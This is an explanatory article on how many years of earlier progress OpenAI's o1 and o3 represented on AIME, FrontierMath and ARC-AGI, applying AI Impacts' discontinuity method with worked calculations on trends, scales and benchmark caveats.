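# How Many Years of Progress Did o1 and o3 Represent on AIME, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI?

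## The models, the three tests and the computing spent per answer

OpenAI released the large language models o1 and o3 to the public between September 2024 and April 2025. They brought wide attention to reasoning models, which are language models trained through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Earlier language models had done badly on AIME, a school mathematics competition; FrontierMath, a collection of expert-written mathematics problems; and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The new models scored so much higher that observers disagreed about how to interpret the improvement. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, described a "step-function increase" in what AI could do. A primer from the research group Epoch AI instead placed reasoning models within a longer trend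 of AI systems gradually taking on new tasks.

### What reinforcement learning changed

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Developers used to train these models in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's parameters to make it better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text, which teaches it language, facts and a good deal of written mathematics. In post-training, they turn the model into a usable assistant, often with people's ratings of its answers. For several years, most progress came from making pre-training bigger.

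Such a model produces its answer one token at a time and uses roughly the same amount of computing for each token. It therefore uses more computing on a hard problem only if it writes more. Users found that asking for step-by-step work could help, but according to Epoch AI, models like the original GPT-4 gained little when simply asked to think for longer.

Reinforcement learning on chains of thought changed that. OpenAI has not published its recipe for o1 and keeps the raw chains of thought hidden from users, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method openly a few months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts from an ordinary pre-trained model and puts it through a loop:

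1. Pick a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical solution.
2. Let the model write 16 responses, each with reasoning first and a final answer after it.
3. Reward each response for a correct final answer and for following the required layout. Nothing grades the reasoning itself.
4. Adjust the parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
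5. Do the same with other questions, 32 at a time, for 10,400 steps.

The size of the push in step 4 depends on how a response compares with the other 15. If response *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.9, so rarer successes get more weight. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that question.

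The model's responses grew steadily longer during training, although nobody instructed it to write more. It began to check its work and to try other approaches when one failed. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

The training improved the reasoning and made long reasoning worth paying for. It was cheap at first. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord guesses that it added something like 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. Most of the extra expense was for inference compute, the computing used when a model answers a question.

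### Four dates and two models called o3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on September 12, 2024. The announcement gave scores for the full o1, but the public could use only an early version, o1-preview, until the full model was released on December 5. On December 20, OpenAI presented results for o1's successor, o3, which was still unreleased. It released a model under that name on April 16, 2025, and has since withdrawn it from ChatGPT. In the release announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had increased both reinforcement-learning compute and reasoning at answer time by another factor of ten while developing o3.

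The o3 that OpenAI released in April is a different model from the December version, which is now called o3-preview. ARC Prize tested both, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences. The released o3 accepts images as well as text, and OpenAI tuned it for chat and other products. It also cannot use as much computing per question as o3-preview could.

OpenAI also trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, about 300 of them, but did not train the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI. (ARC Prize wrote in April that the figure was 75% of the whole dataset, but its December account is more precise.) This broke no rule, because those puzzles exist for practice. But the o1 models had no such tuning, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out, and in December ARC Prize had not yet tested a version of o3 without it. Comparing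 o1 with o3-preview on ARC-AGI therefore mixes general progress with an unknown gain from training on the puzzles. Plotting o3-preview and the released o3 as one model is also misleading, because the December scores came from a system that OpenAI never released to customers.

### AIME

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12, its two qualifying contests. Contestants have three hours for 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so grading can be automatic and guesses are rarely correct.

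The first problem in Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME I Problems* concerns a woman who walks 9 kilometres each morning and stops at a coffee shop for a fixed time. The outing, including the stop, takes 4 hours if she walks at *s* kilometres per hour and 2 hours 24 minutes at *s* + 2. The solver must find how many minutes it takes at *s* + ½. The two outings differ only in walking time, so 9/*s* − 9/(*s* + 2) = 1.6 hours, which gives *s* = 2.5. At that speed she walks for 3.6 hours, which leaves 24 minutes for the stop. At 3 kilometres per hour she walks for 180 minutes, so the outing takes 204 minutes.

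Later problems are much harder, but they still need only school mathematics and some ingenuity. The test is small, and in 2024 the MAA's two versions, AIME I and AIME II, had 30 problems in total, so each was worth 3.3 percentage points. The problems and their solutions also appear on the web soon after the exam, so later models may be trained on them.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to be difficult and to have no public answers. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in November 2024 as a set of hundreds of unpublished problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped create. A specialist typically needs hours, and sometimes days, to solve a problem. One sample asks for a polynomial of degree 19 such that, roughly, a curve built from it splits into a particular pattern of simpler curves.

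Each FrontierMath answer is a large number or another mathematical object that a program can check, and the designers aimed for less than a 1% chance of guessing it correctly. Unlike an AIME contestant, a model may write and run code as it works. In the current setup, it may also use up to a million tokens on each problem.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* explains that Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and that Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A model's overall score can therefore rise a long way on the easier tiers before it solves any Tier 4 problems.

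OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its solutions, which affects how far the scores can be trusted. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all of them except a 50-problem holdout set. No other developer had this access, though it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

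FrontierMath's answer key also had many mistakes. At launch, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second review that about one problem in 20 had an error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* documents a June 2026 revision that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the 350 in the old version. A correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong, so scores from 2024 and 2025 are not directly comparable with scores on the corrected set.

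### ARC-AGI-1

The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar kinds of problems. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. The same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the example on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page, the rule is to add a dark-blue cell to the missing corner of each L-shaped group of three light-blue cells, making a square.

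No two tasks follow the same logic, and none needs language or specialist knowledge. People find them easy. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, report that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every one. The thousand tasks fall into four sets:

| Set | Tasks | Who can see it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Everyone | Learning the format and the basic concepts |
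| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Everyone | Researchers' own tests |
| Semi-private | 100, harder | Unpublished, but sent to commercial models over the internet | Tests of commercial models |
| Private | 100, harder | ARC Prize only | Prize competition, on an offline machine |

The semi-private set is called that because ARC Prize has to send its puzzles over the internet to test models that run on a company's own servers, and some could leak. The scores for OpenAI's models come from this set, while the competition record that goes back to 2020 comes from the private one.

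### Samples, votes and dollars

A sample is one attempt by a model at a problem. Models pick tokens partly at random, so two samples on the same problem can give different answers. The single-sample score, written pass@1, is the share of problems a model solves with one answer per problem, averaged over runs. In a majority vote of 64, written cons@64, the model answers each problem 64 times and only its most common answer counts.

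A model's single-sample and majority-vote scores can differ widely. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of its samples and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer wins the vote, so the problem adds 0.4 points to the single-sample score but a full point to the majority-vote score. If the other 60% are all the same wrong number, the problem adds nothing to the majority-vote score. OpenAI published both scores for o1, along with a third in which a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. A majority vote over 64 samples also takes about 64 times the computing of a single answer, so comparing a new model's majority-vote score with an old model's single-sample score is a poor comparison.

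Inference compute can thus grow through longer chains of thought or through more samples. Cost per task puts both on one scale:

$$\text{cost per task} = \text{samples per task} \times \text{tokens per sample} \times \text{price per token}$$

ARC Prize ran o3-preview at two settings, 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle. Dividing ARC Prize's token totals by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings. At the larger setting, the model therefore made more attempts of about the same length, and the cost per puzzle rose from tens of dollars to thousands.

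### OpenAI's chart of o1 on AIME

The September 2024 announcement contained two scatter plots of o1's single-sample accuracy on AIME. The left one plots accuracy against the computing used for reinforcement learning, and the right one plots it against the computing used for answering. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computing by the same factor. In both plots, the points rise in a nearly straight line.

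OpenAI left the numbers off the computing axes. Ord worked out that each covers a factor of about 100, and a version that OpenAI later published with labels confirms it. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% with more training and from about 20% to 80% with more computing per answer. A straight line on such a plot has the form

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{compute})$$

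A factor of 100 is two factors of ten, so *b* is about 30 percentage points for computing spent on answering and about 16 or 17 for computing spent on training. Doubling the computing per answer therefore added roughly 9 points, and doubling the computing for reinforcement learning added roughly 5.

The line cannot continue indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100%, and Ord takes it to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. The steady climb is also less impressive than it looks because, as Forethought stresses, the axis is logarithmic, and each further 30 points takes ten times as much computing as the last 30. The shape is also not proof that o1 reasons well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes the same pattern in work by Ryan Greenblatt, who had the older GPT-4o write up to 2,048 candidate programs for each ARC puzzle and checked them against the puzzle's examples.

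The right-hand plot shows that o1's AIME score ranges from about 20% to about 80%, depending on how much computing goes into each answer. A trend line through the best scores of successive models can therefore rise because the models improved or because someone used more computing per question.

Did o1 and o3 break the trend that earlier models set on these tests? If so, how many years would it have taken to reach the same scores at the earlier rate of progress?

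## How a jump is converted into years of earlier progress

The practice of measuring a jump in years comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), a collection of historical case studies. The research group wanted to know how often a technology jumps ahead of its past trend, as a baseline for what to expect from AI. It needed one measure for ships, bridges and explosives, so it asked how many years the past trend would have taken to produce the same improvement.

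AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation. It divides the gain over the last result by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracts the years that passed between the two results:

$$\text{size} = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity size is 95 years.

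Because the calculation subtracts expected progress, catching up to the trend does not count. If a record stalls for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the size of the jump is zero.

For an exponential trend, which grows by a steady percentage each year, the same calculation uses logarithms:

$$\text{size} = \frac{\ln(s_{\text{new}} / s_{\text{last}})}{g} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

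Here *g* is the earlier yearly growth of the logarithm. The choice between the two versions can change the result a lot. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, describes how the longest suspension-bridge span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat that record by more than 500 metres. At 3.8 metres a year, that was a jump of at least 130 years. But if the earlier growth was exponential, at about 1.1% a year, the same 500 metres was a jump of only about 54 years.

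### The rules for choosing the earlier rate

Most of AI Impacts' rules concern the earlier rate of progress. A result needs at least two earlier ones, since one isn't enough to calculate a rate. The group also excludes results whose value is too ambiguous, and results that probably follow missing ones, because a missing result makes the next known one look like a bigger jump than it was.

A researcher then judges the shape of the earlier trend. AI Impacts assumes a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly follow something else, and it does not search for better-fitting curves. The researcher usually treats a trend as linear if it does not bend upward, and leans toward exponential in ambiguous cases. This choice can change the result greatly. AI Impacts puts the 1858 steamship *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships,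 but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises.

The group also chooses which years to include. If a record was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, the group may compare a 1992 result with growth since 1967 alone. The rate is the average yearly growth between the first and last points in the chosen period, not the slope of a best-fit line. The group recalculates it at each new point, so a jump raises the rate used to judge the next result.

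The group recognises a new trend only after two jumps in a row, so a lasting speed-up counts as just two jumps. Suppose a record climbs from 0 to 20 over 20 years and then starts gaining 25 a year. The first of these gains is a jump of 24 years at the old rate of 1 a year. It raises the average rate to 45/21, or about 2.1 a year, so the second gain is a jump of about 11 years. The third is measured against the new rate of 25 a year, so it is a jump of zero years.

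Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when they are cold enough, are a similar case. In 1986 and 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted made three jumps, equal to 26, 140 and 10 years of earlier progress. The rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvins per year.

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of earlier progress and large if it equals at least a hundred. A researcher judges separately whether the jump is a robust discontinuity, meaning that it clearly departs from a well-established trend. If the earlier points are few or scattered, any line through them is fairly unreliable, and a new point that misses it by decades need not be surprising.

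Analysts must also choose how much hindsight to use. When aircraft first crossed the Atlantic, steamship progress could have been linear or exponential. Later voyages showed that it was linear, and Korzekwa writes that on that trend steamships would have needed 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. A forecaster who had read the trend as exponential at the time would have been wrong by much less. AI Impacts mostly used hindsight because it wanted to describe what had happened. Judging how surprised people should have been by a result requires using the data they had at the time.

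### What the group found, and the two AI cases

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps in 20 of them that were each equal to at least ten years of earlier progress. It judged 14 of the jumps both large and robust. Ten events produced these 14, because some events caused jumps in more than one trend. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress over earlier explosives in energy released per unit of weight. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps.

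These figures are high for technology in general because AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* takes 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and counts 12 (24%) with a "big" discontinuity. Its author guesses that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust discontinuity, which would be 8% of technologies, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. The count is also a rough guide, since it rests on one person's quick reading about each technology, but it fits the view that large jumps are uncommon without being extremely rare.

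Two of AI Impacts' case studies concern AI, and neither contains a ten-year jump. One covers AlexNet, the neural network that mislabelled 16.4% of images in the 2012 ImageNet competition, when every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at 3 years of earlier progress using the raw error rate, 4 using its logarithm and 6 using its reciprocal. AI Impacts considers steady progress least plausible on the raw scale, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

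AlexNet is a weak precedent. The competition had run only twice before, so the earlier rate rests on a single year's change. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate in 2010 as 28.2%. A three-year jump for AlexNet implies an error rate of about 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points in a year. At that rate, a program that labelled every image correctly in 2012 would have made 10.75 years of progress in one year, a jump of 9.75 years, so no program could have reached the ten-year threshold on the raw scale.

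Chess has a much longer record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018, using Elo ratings, which rise with wins and have no upper limit. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line, with one notable jump in 2008 equal to four years of earlier progress. Part of that jump came from faster computers, because the list's organisers moved some programs to new hardware at about the time Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. Other rating lists that kept the same hardware also recorded a large jump, so better software accounts for some of the gain.

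### The ceiling on a test scored from 0 to 100

The limit that affected AlexNet applies to any test with a maximum score. If the best score rose in a straight line from zero to *p* percent over *T* years, the earlier rate is *p*/*T* points a year. Only 100 − *p* points remain, so the largest possible jump is

$$\text{largest jump} \approx \frac{T\,(100 - p)}{p}\ \text{years}$$

less the time since the last result. With a five-year record, it works out as follows:

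| Best earlier score | Largest possible jump |
|---|---|
| 1% | 495 years |
| 5% | 95 years |
| 10% | 45 years |
| 33% | 10 years |
| 50% | 5 years |
| 80% | 1.25 years |

A jump of ten years is possible only if earlier systems had scored below about 33% when there are five years of data, or below about 17% when there are two. If earlier models already scored 60% on a test, a finding of "no discontinuity" gives almost no information about the new model, because even a perfect score would have led to the same finding.

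A score stuck near zero causes the opposite problem. If the best model went from 0% to 1% in five years, a gain of 50 points equals 250 years of progress at the earlier rate. If it had reached 2%, which on a test of 100 tasks takes just one more correct answer, the same gain equals 125 years.

Small tests cannot measure such low scores precisely. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends calculating error margins for small tests with methods that still work when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. One of these methods starts by treating all true success rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the result. By that method, a model that fails all 30 problems has a 95% probability of having a true success rate between about 0.1% and 11%. With those two rates and a five-year record, the ceiling formula gives a largest possible jump of anywhere from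 about 40 years to several thousand.

### Raw points or log-odds

Researchers who work with percentages near 0 or 100 often convert them to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between right and wrong answers:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{100 - p}$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6, while 10% has −2.2 and 1% has −4.6. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%.

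The case for this scale in AI is that test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Models first fail nearly everything, then improve quickly through the middle of the range, and finally run out of questions to gain on. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who place many tests on one scale, assume that

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Taking log-odds of both sides leaves α(*C* − *D*), a straight line in capability. If capability grows steadily, log-odds do too, and raw scores do not. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar S-shape when it compares the scores that models can attain after post-training with the logarithm of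 their pre-training compute.

Past scores support log-odds less clearly than theory does. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted three curves to the record scores on each of five tests. A logistic curve fitted best on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A straight line fitted best on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and a lopsided S-curve fitted best on the programming test HumanEval. Each fit used only 7 to 10 record scores, and on MMLU the three curves were almost tied. These records are too short to rule out using raw points.

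The choice can affect whether a jump counts as more than ten years of earlier progress. The table shows three invented histories in which the earlier trend lasts four years and the new result comes one year later.

| Earlier trend | New score | Jump in raw points | Jump in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 50% | 44 years | 6 years |
| 10% to 20% | 60% | 15 years | 8 years |
| 50% to 80% | 98% | 1.4 years | 6 years |

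Measured in raw percentage points, the jump looks huge where earlier scores were low and tiny where they were high. Measured in log-odds, it is a similar size on all three benchmarks. On the log-odds scale, a climb from 1% to 5% counts as substantial earlier progress, and the last few points before 100% count as hard to gain.

The choice of scale matters in other fields too. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the 1931 record for travelling around the world by air 11 years ahead of trend when measured in days, and 40.5 years ahead when measured in the logarithm of days. The straight-line trend in days is clearly flawed because it eventually predicts a negative travel time.

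Log-odds also have a defect, because a score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite value on the scale. A score of 0% has odds of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. If the earlier trend starts at 0%, its rate is infinite, so any later jump converts to zero years of progress. If the last score before the jump was 0%, the jump itself is infinite.

The usual fix is to replace zero with a small number, but researchers choose different numbers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) raises every AI test score below 0.5% to 0.5% before converting it. In food testing, *Interlaboratory Validation of a DNA Metabarcoding Assay for Mammalian and Poultry Species* sets the log-odds of zero to −15, which corresponds to about 0.00003%.

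The value that replaces a zero score affects the answer. For example, suppose the best score on a test rises from 0% to 5% in four years and then reaches 50% a year later. The jump is about 6 years if the zero is replaced with 1%, about 4 years if it is replaced with 0.5%, and 0 years if its log-odds are set to −15. Anyone using log-odds on a record with a zero should state the replacement and try at least one other.

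Converting a jump using raw points also fails if every earlier score was zero, because the earlier rate of progress is then zero and any gain equals infinitely many years of it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets aside cases in which a measure rises from zero for the first time. Every new measure has such a rise, and it doesn't break an ongoing trend.

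Models can also improve while their scores stay at zero. Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. When models first solve a few problems, some of the apparent jump is earlier progress that the test was too hard to detect.

### Ten years as a threshold in a young field

The ten-year threshold suits chess, with its 34 years of ratings, better than it suits language models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had to add an older result for GPT-3.5 to extend its main capability series back to March 2022, two and a half years before o1-preview. Another of its series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which left little statistical power to detect a break. Even on a test with five years of earlier results, claiming that a model jumped 20 years ahead means extending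 the trend by at least another 20 years, and nobody knows whether it would have stayed straight for that long.

Short records also make it hard to tell a jump from ordinary variation. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies and treated each as a random walk with drift. In this model, each year's change is a steady rate plus a random shock:

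$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of cost, μ is the steady rate and *n* is the shock. The natural estimate of μ is the average yearly change, which is the last value of *y* minus the first, divided by the number of years between them. AI Impacts uses the same rule, so ignoring the points in between is less crude than it looks.

Unlike AI Impacts' count of years, this approach comes with error margins. If *m* earlier changes have a standard deviation of *K*, and the shocks follow a normal distribution, the 95% margin for the next change is

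$$\pm\, t_{m-1}\,K\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{m}}$$

where *t* is a standard statistical multiplier that grows when data are scarce. With ten earlier changes, a new result stands out if its change differs from the average by about 2.4*K*. With four, it has to differ by about 3.6*K*, and with two, by almost 16*K*. With AI Impacts' minimum of two earlier points there is only one earlier change, so there is a rate but no way to estimate *K* at all.

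When progress is fast, even a very large jump can amount to less than ten years of earlier progress. In a comment under *a prior for technological discontinuities*, one reader imagined a secret government project that spent about $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. The reader calculated that, at the rate at which AI computing was then growing, this 10,000-fold increase would be a jump of slightly under four years. That is too small for AI Impacts to record as a discontinuity, although the world could hardly overlook it.

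The ten-year threshold is still useful for comparing AI with AI Impacts' historical cases, which use the same threshold, but it is a poor test of whether a jump in AI matters, or even whether it happened. A jump can fall short of ten years because scores reached the test's maximum, or exceed ten years because earlier models scored close to zero. The size in years is more informative when reported with the earlier trend, the scale and the length of the record. AlexNet's three-year jump was measured against a trend based on a single year, whereas the four-year jump in chess followed more than two decades of regular progress. AI Impacts called the chess jump notable for that reason, although it was well below the threshold.

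## ARC-AGI: one result, several earlier trends

ARC-AGI-1 has a longer record than FrontierMath, and many kinds of AI system had attempted it before o3-preview in December 2024. ARC Prize measured o3-preview at 75.7% on the semi-private set with 6 samples per puzzle, and at 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times as much compute. The number of years of progress those scores represent depends on which earlier systems are included in the trend.

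ARC Prize tested several of the earlier models in September 2024. The GPT-4 and o1 scores below come from a list by ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop, which Nathan Lambert reproduces in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024).

| System | Date | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% (set not stated) | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2% (set not stated) | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5% | 9% |
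| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 14% | 21% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% | 21.2% |
| o1, highest setting | December 2024 | 32% | – |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | 91.5% |

Knoop's list gives o1-preview 21%, its score on the public set. It scored 18% on the semi-private set, which is where the o3-preview scores come from. Every model with scores on both sets did better on the public one, by 3 to 7 points, so a trend that mixes the two contains errors of that size.

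### GPT models alone

ARC Prize's announcement compared o3-preview with OpenAI's own earlier models, which took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. That is 1.25 points a year. GPT-4o came out about seven months, or 0.6 years, before the o3-preview result, so the discontinuity sizes are

$$\frac{75.7 - 5}{1.25} - 0.6 \approx 56 \text{ years} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{87.5 - 5}{1.25} - 0.6 \approx 65 \text{ years}$$

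A perfect score would have been 95 points above GPT-4o's, or 76 years of progress at the earlier rate. Both results are far above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and the higher one is close to the 76-year maximum.

The earlier rate is very uncertain, though, because it is based on GPT-4o solving about five puzzles out of 100. The method for small tests described earlier gives a 95% probability that GPT-4o's true success rate is between about 2.2% and 11.2%. The 56-year jump becomes about 133 years at the low end of that range and about 22 years at the high end.

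The estimate also depends heavily on the test set. GPT-4o scored 9% on the public set, so if GPT-3 would have scored 0% there too, the earlier rate was 2.25 points a year. At that rate, the jumps to o3-preview's public scores of 82.8% and 91.5% represent about 32 and 36 years of progress. The estimate is a little over half as large with this test set, even though the models are the same and the puzzles are of the same kind.

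The trend also leaves out other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model released a month after GPT-4o, scored 14% on the semi-private set. A line from GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by about 3.4 points a year, and at that rate o3-preview's jumps represent about 17 and 21 years of progress. These are still substantial by AI Impacts' standard, but adding one competitor's model cuts the original figures by about two-thirds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet should be included if the question is how far language models in general had come.

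### Counting o1 as part of the trend

Between GPT-4o and o3-preview, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1. With the rate recalculated at each new point, as AI Impacts does, the rise from GPT-4o to o3-preview is three jumps:

1. From GPT-4o's 5% to o1-preview's 18% is 13 points. At 1.25 points a year that is 10.4 years of progress, and it took four months, so the jump is about 10.1 years.
2. The average rate since GPT-3 is now about 4.2 points a year. From 18% to o1's 32% is a jump of about 3 years.
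3. The rate is now 32 points in about 4.5 years, or 7.1 a year. From 32% to o3-preview's 75.7% is a jump of about 6 years, and to 87.5% about 8.

The three jumps add up to about 21 years at the higher o3-preview score, compared with 65 years when o1-preview and o1 are left out. The totals differ because each jump raises the rate used to judge the next one, so a steep climb amounts to fewer years when it is measured at more points.

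In this version, o3-preview's jump is less than ten years, but even a perfect score would have fallen short, because at 7.1 points a year the 68 points between o1 and 100% equal only 9.6 years. Only o1-preview's jump reaches ten years, and solving one fewer puzzle would have lowered its score to 17% and its jump to about 9.3 years. If the trend includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview's jump shrinks to less than one year.

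Knoop's list also includes o1 Pro, a version of o1 that uses more compute per question, at about 50%. Counting that score as the last result before o3-preview raises the earlier rate to about 11 points a year and cuts the jumps to about 2 and 3 years. The 50% score is approximate, and Lambert does not say which test set it comes from, so it is better as a check on the other numbers than as a main input.

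o1-preview and o1 may instead have begun a new trend. They were 14 points and 12 weeks apart, a rate of about 61 points a year. At that rate, o3-preview's jumps represent about 0.7 and 0.9 years of progress. With o1-preview's public score of 21.2% instead of 18%, they represent about 0.9 and 1.1 years.

AI Impacts' rules give little support for this reading. They require two jumps in a row, and the second one here, from o1-preview to o1, is only about 3 years. Two scores 12 weeks apart are also a poor basis for a rate used to judge a third, especially when the models used different amounts of computing. At 61 points a year, even a perfect score would have been a jump of only 1.1 years.

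### The best system of any kind

Before o3-preview, the best systems on ARC-AGI were always built specifically for its puzzles, rather than general-purpose language models answering them directly. By 2024, some of these specialised systems included a language model. Some searched through combinations of simple grid operations, such as rotating or recolouring shapes, until they found one that reproduced the examples. Others used a neural network to guide the search or adjusted a network's parameters on each new puzzle. ARC Prize notes that brute-force search alone could solve up to about half of the tasks, years before GPT-4o reached 5%.

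Chollet and colleagues report that the record on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. If we take the record as zero when the benchmark launched in 2019, it rose by an average of 11.1 points a year over five years. At that rate, the jumps from 55.5% to o3-preview's scores represent about 1.7 and 2.8 years of progress.

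That starting point overstates the earlier rate of progress, because some programs could solve ARC puzzles almost from the start. If the record was already 20% in mid-2020, it rose about 8 points a year after that, and the jumps equal about 2.4 and 3.9 years of progress. Under either assumption, o3-preview was a few years ahead of the best earlier systems.

The Kaggle record comes from the private set, while o3-preview's scores come from the semi-private set. ARC Prize lists an earlier system by Jeremy Berman at 53.6% on the semi-private set, close to the Kaggle record, so the difference in test sets does not explain much of o3-preview's lead of at least 20 points.

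ARC Prize also reported that a large ensemble of Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set, which is between o3-preview's 75.7% with 6 samples and its 87.5% with 1,024. If 81% were the earlier record, the higher o3-preview score would represent less than half a year of progress, and the lower one would represent none. But ARC Prize did not explain how it combined the entries. If it counted a puzzle as solved whenever any entry solved it, 81% is more than a working system could get with two attempts per puzzle. The ensemble does show that existing methods, taken together, could already solve most of the puzzles.

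The table below collects the calculations in raw points. The last column gives the jump that a perfect score would have produced.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Jump to 75.7% | Jump to 87.5% | Jump to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4o | 1.25 | 56 years | 65 years | 75 years |
| GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.4 | 17 years | 21 years | 24 years |
| GPT-3 to o1 | 7.1 | 6 years | 8 years | 9.5 years |
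| o1-preview to o1 | 61 | 0.7 years | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |
| Best system, from 0% in 2019 | 11.1 | 1.7 years | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |
| Best system, from 20% in 2020 | 8.0 | 2.4 years | 3.9 years | 5.5 years |

Using log-odds changes the GPT-only figure most, because that trend lies entirely at the bottom of the scale. Log-odds are undefined at zero, so GPT-3's score has to be replaced with a small positive one. Using 1% gives jumps of about 9 and 11 years, and using 0.5% gives about 6 and 8. Starting from GPT-4's 2% in March 2023 avoids the zero and gives about 4 and 5 years, but that trend covers only 14 months of progress. The 56 and 65 years therefore depend on assuming that a point gained near zero is as easy as a point gained in the middle of the test.

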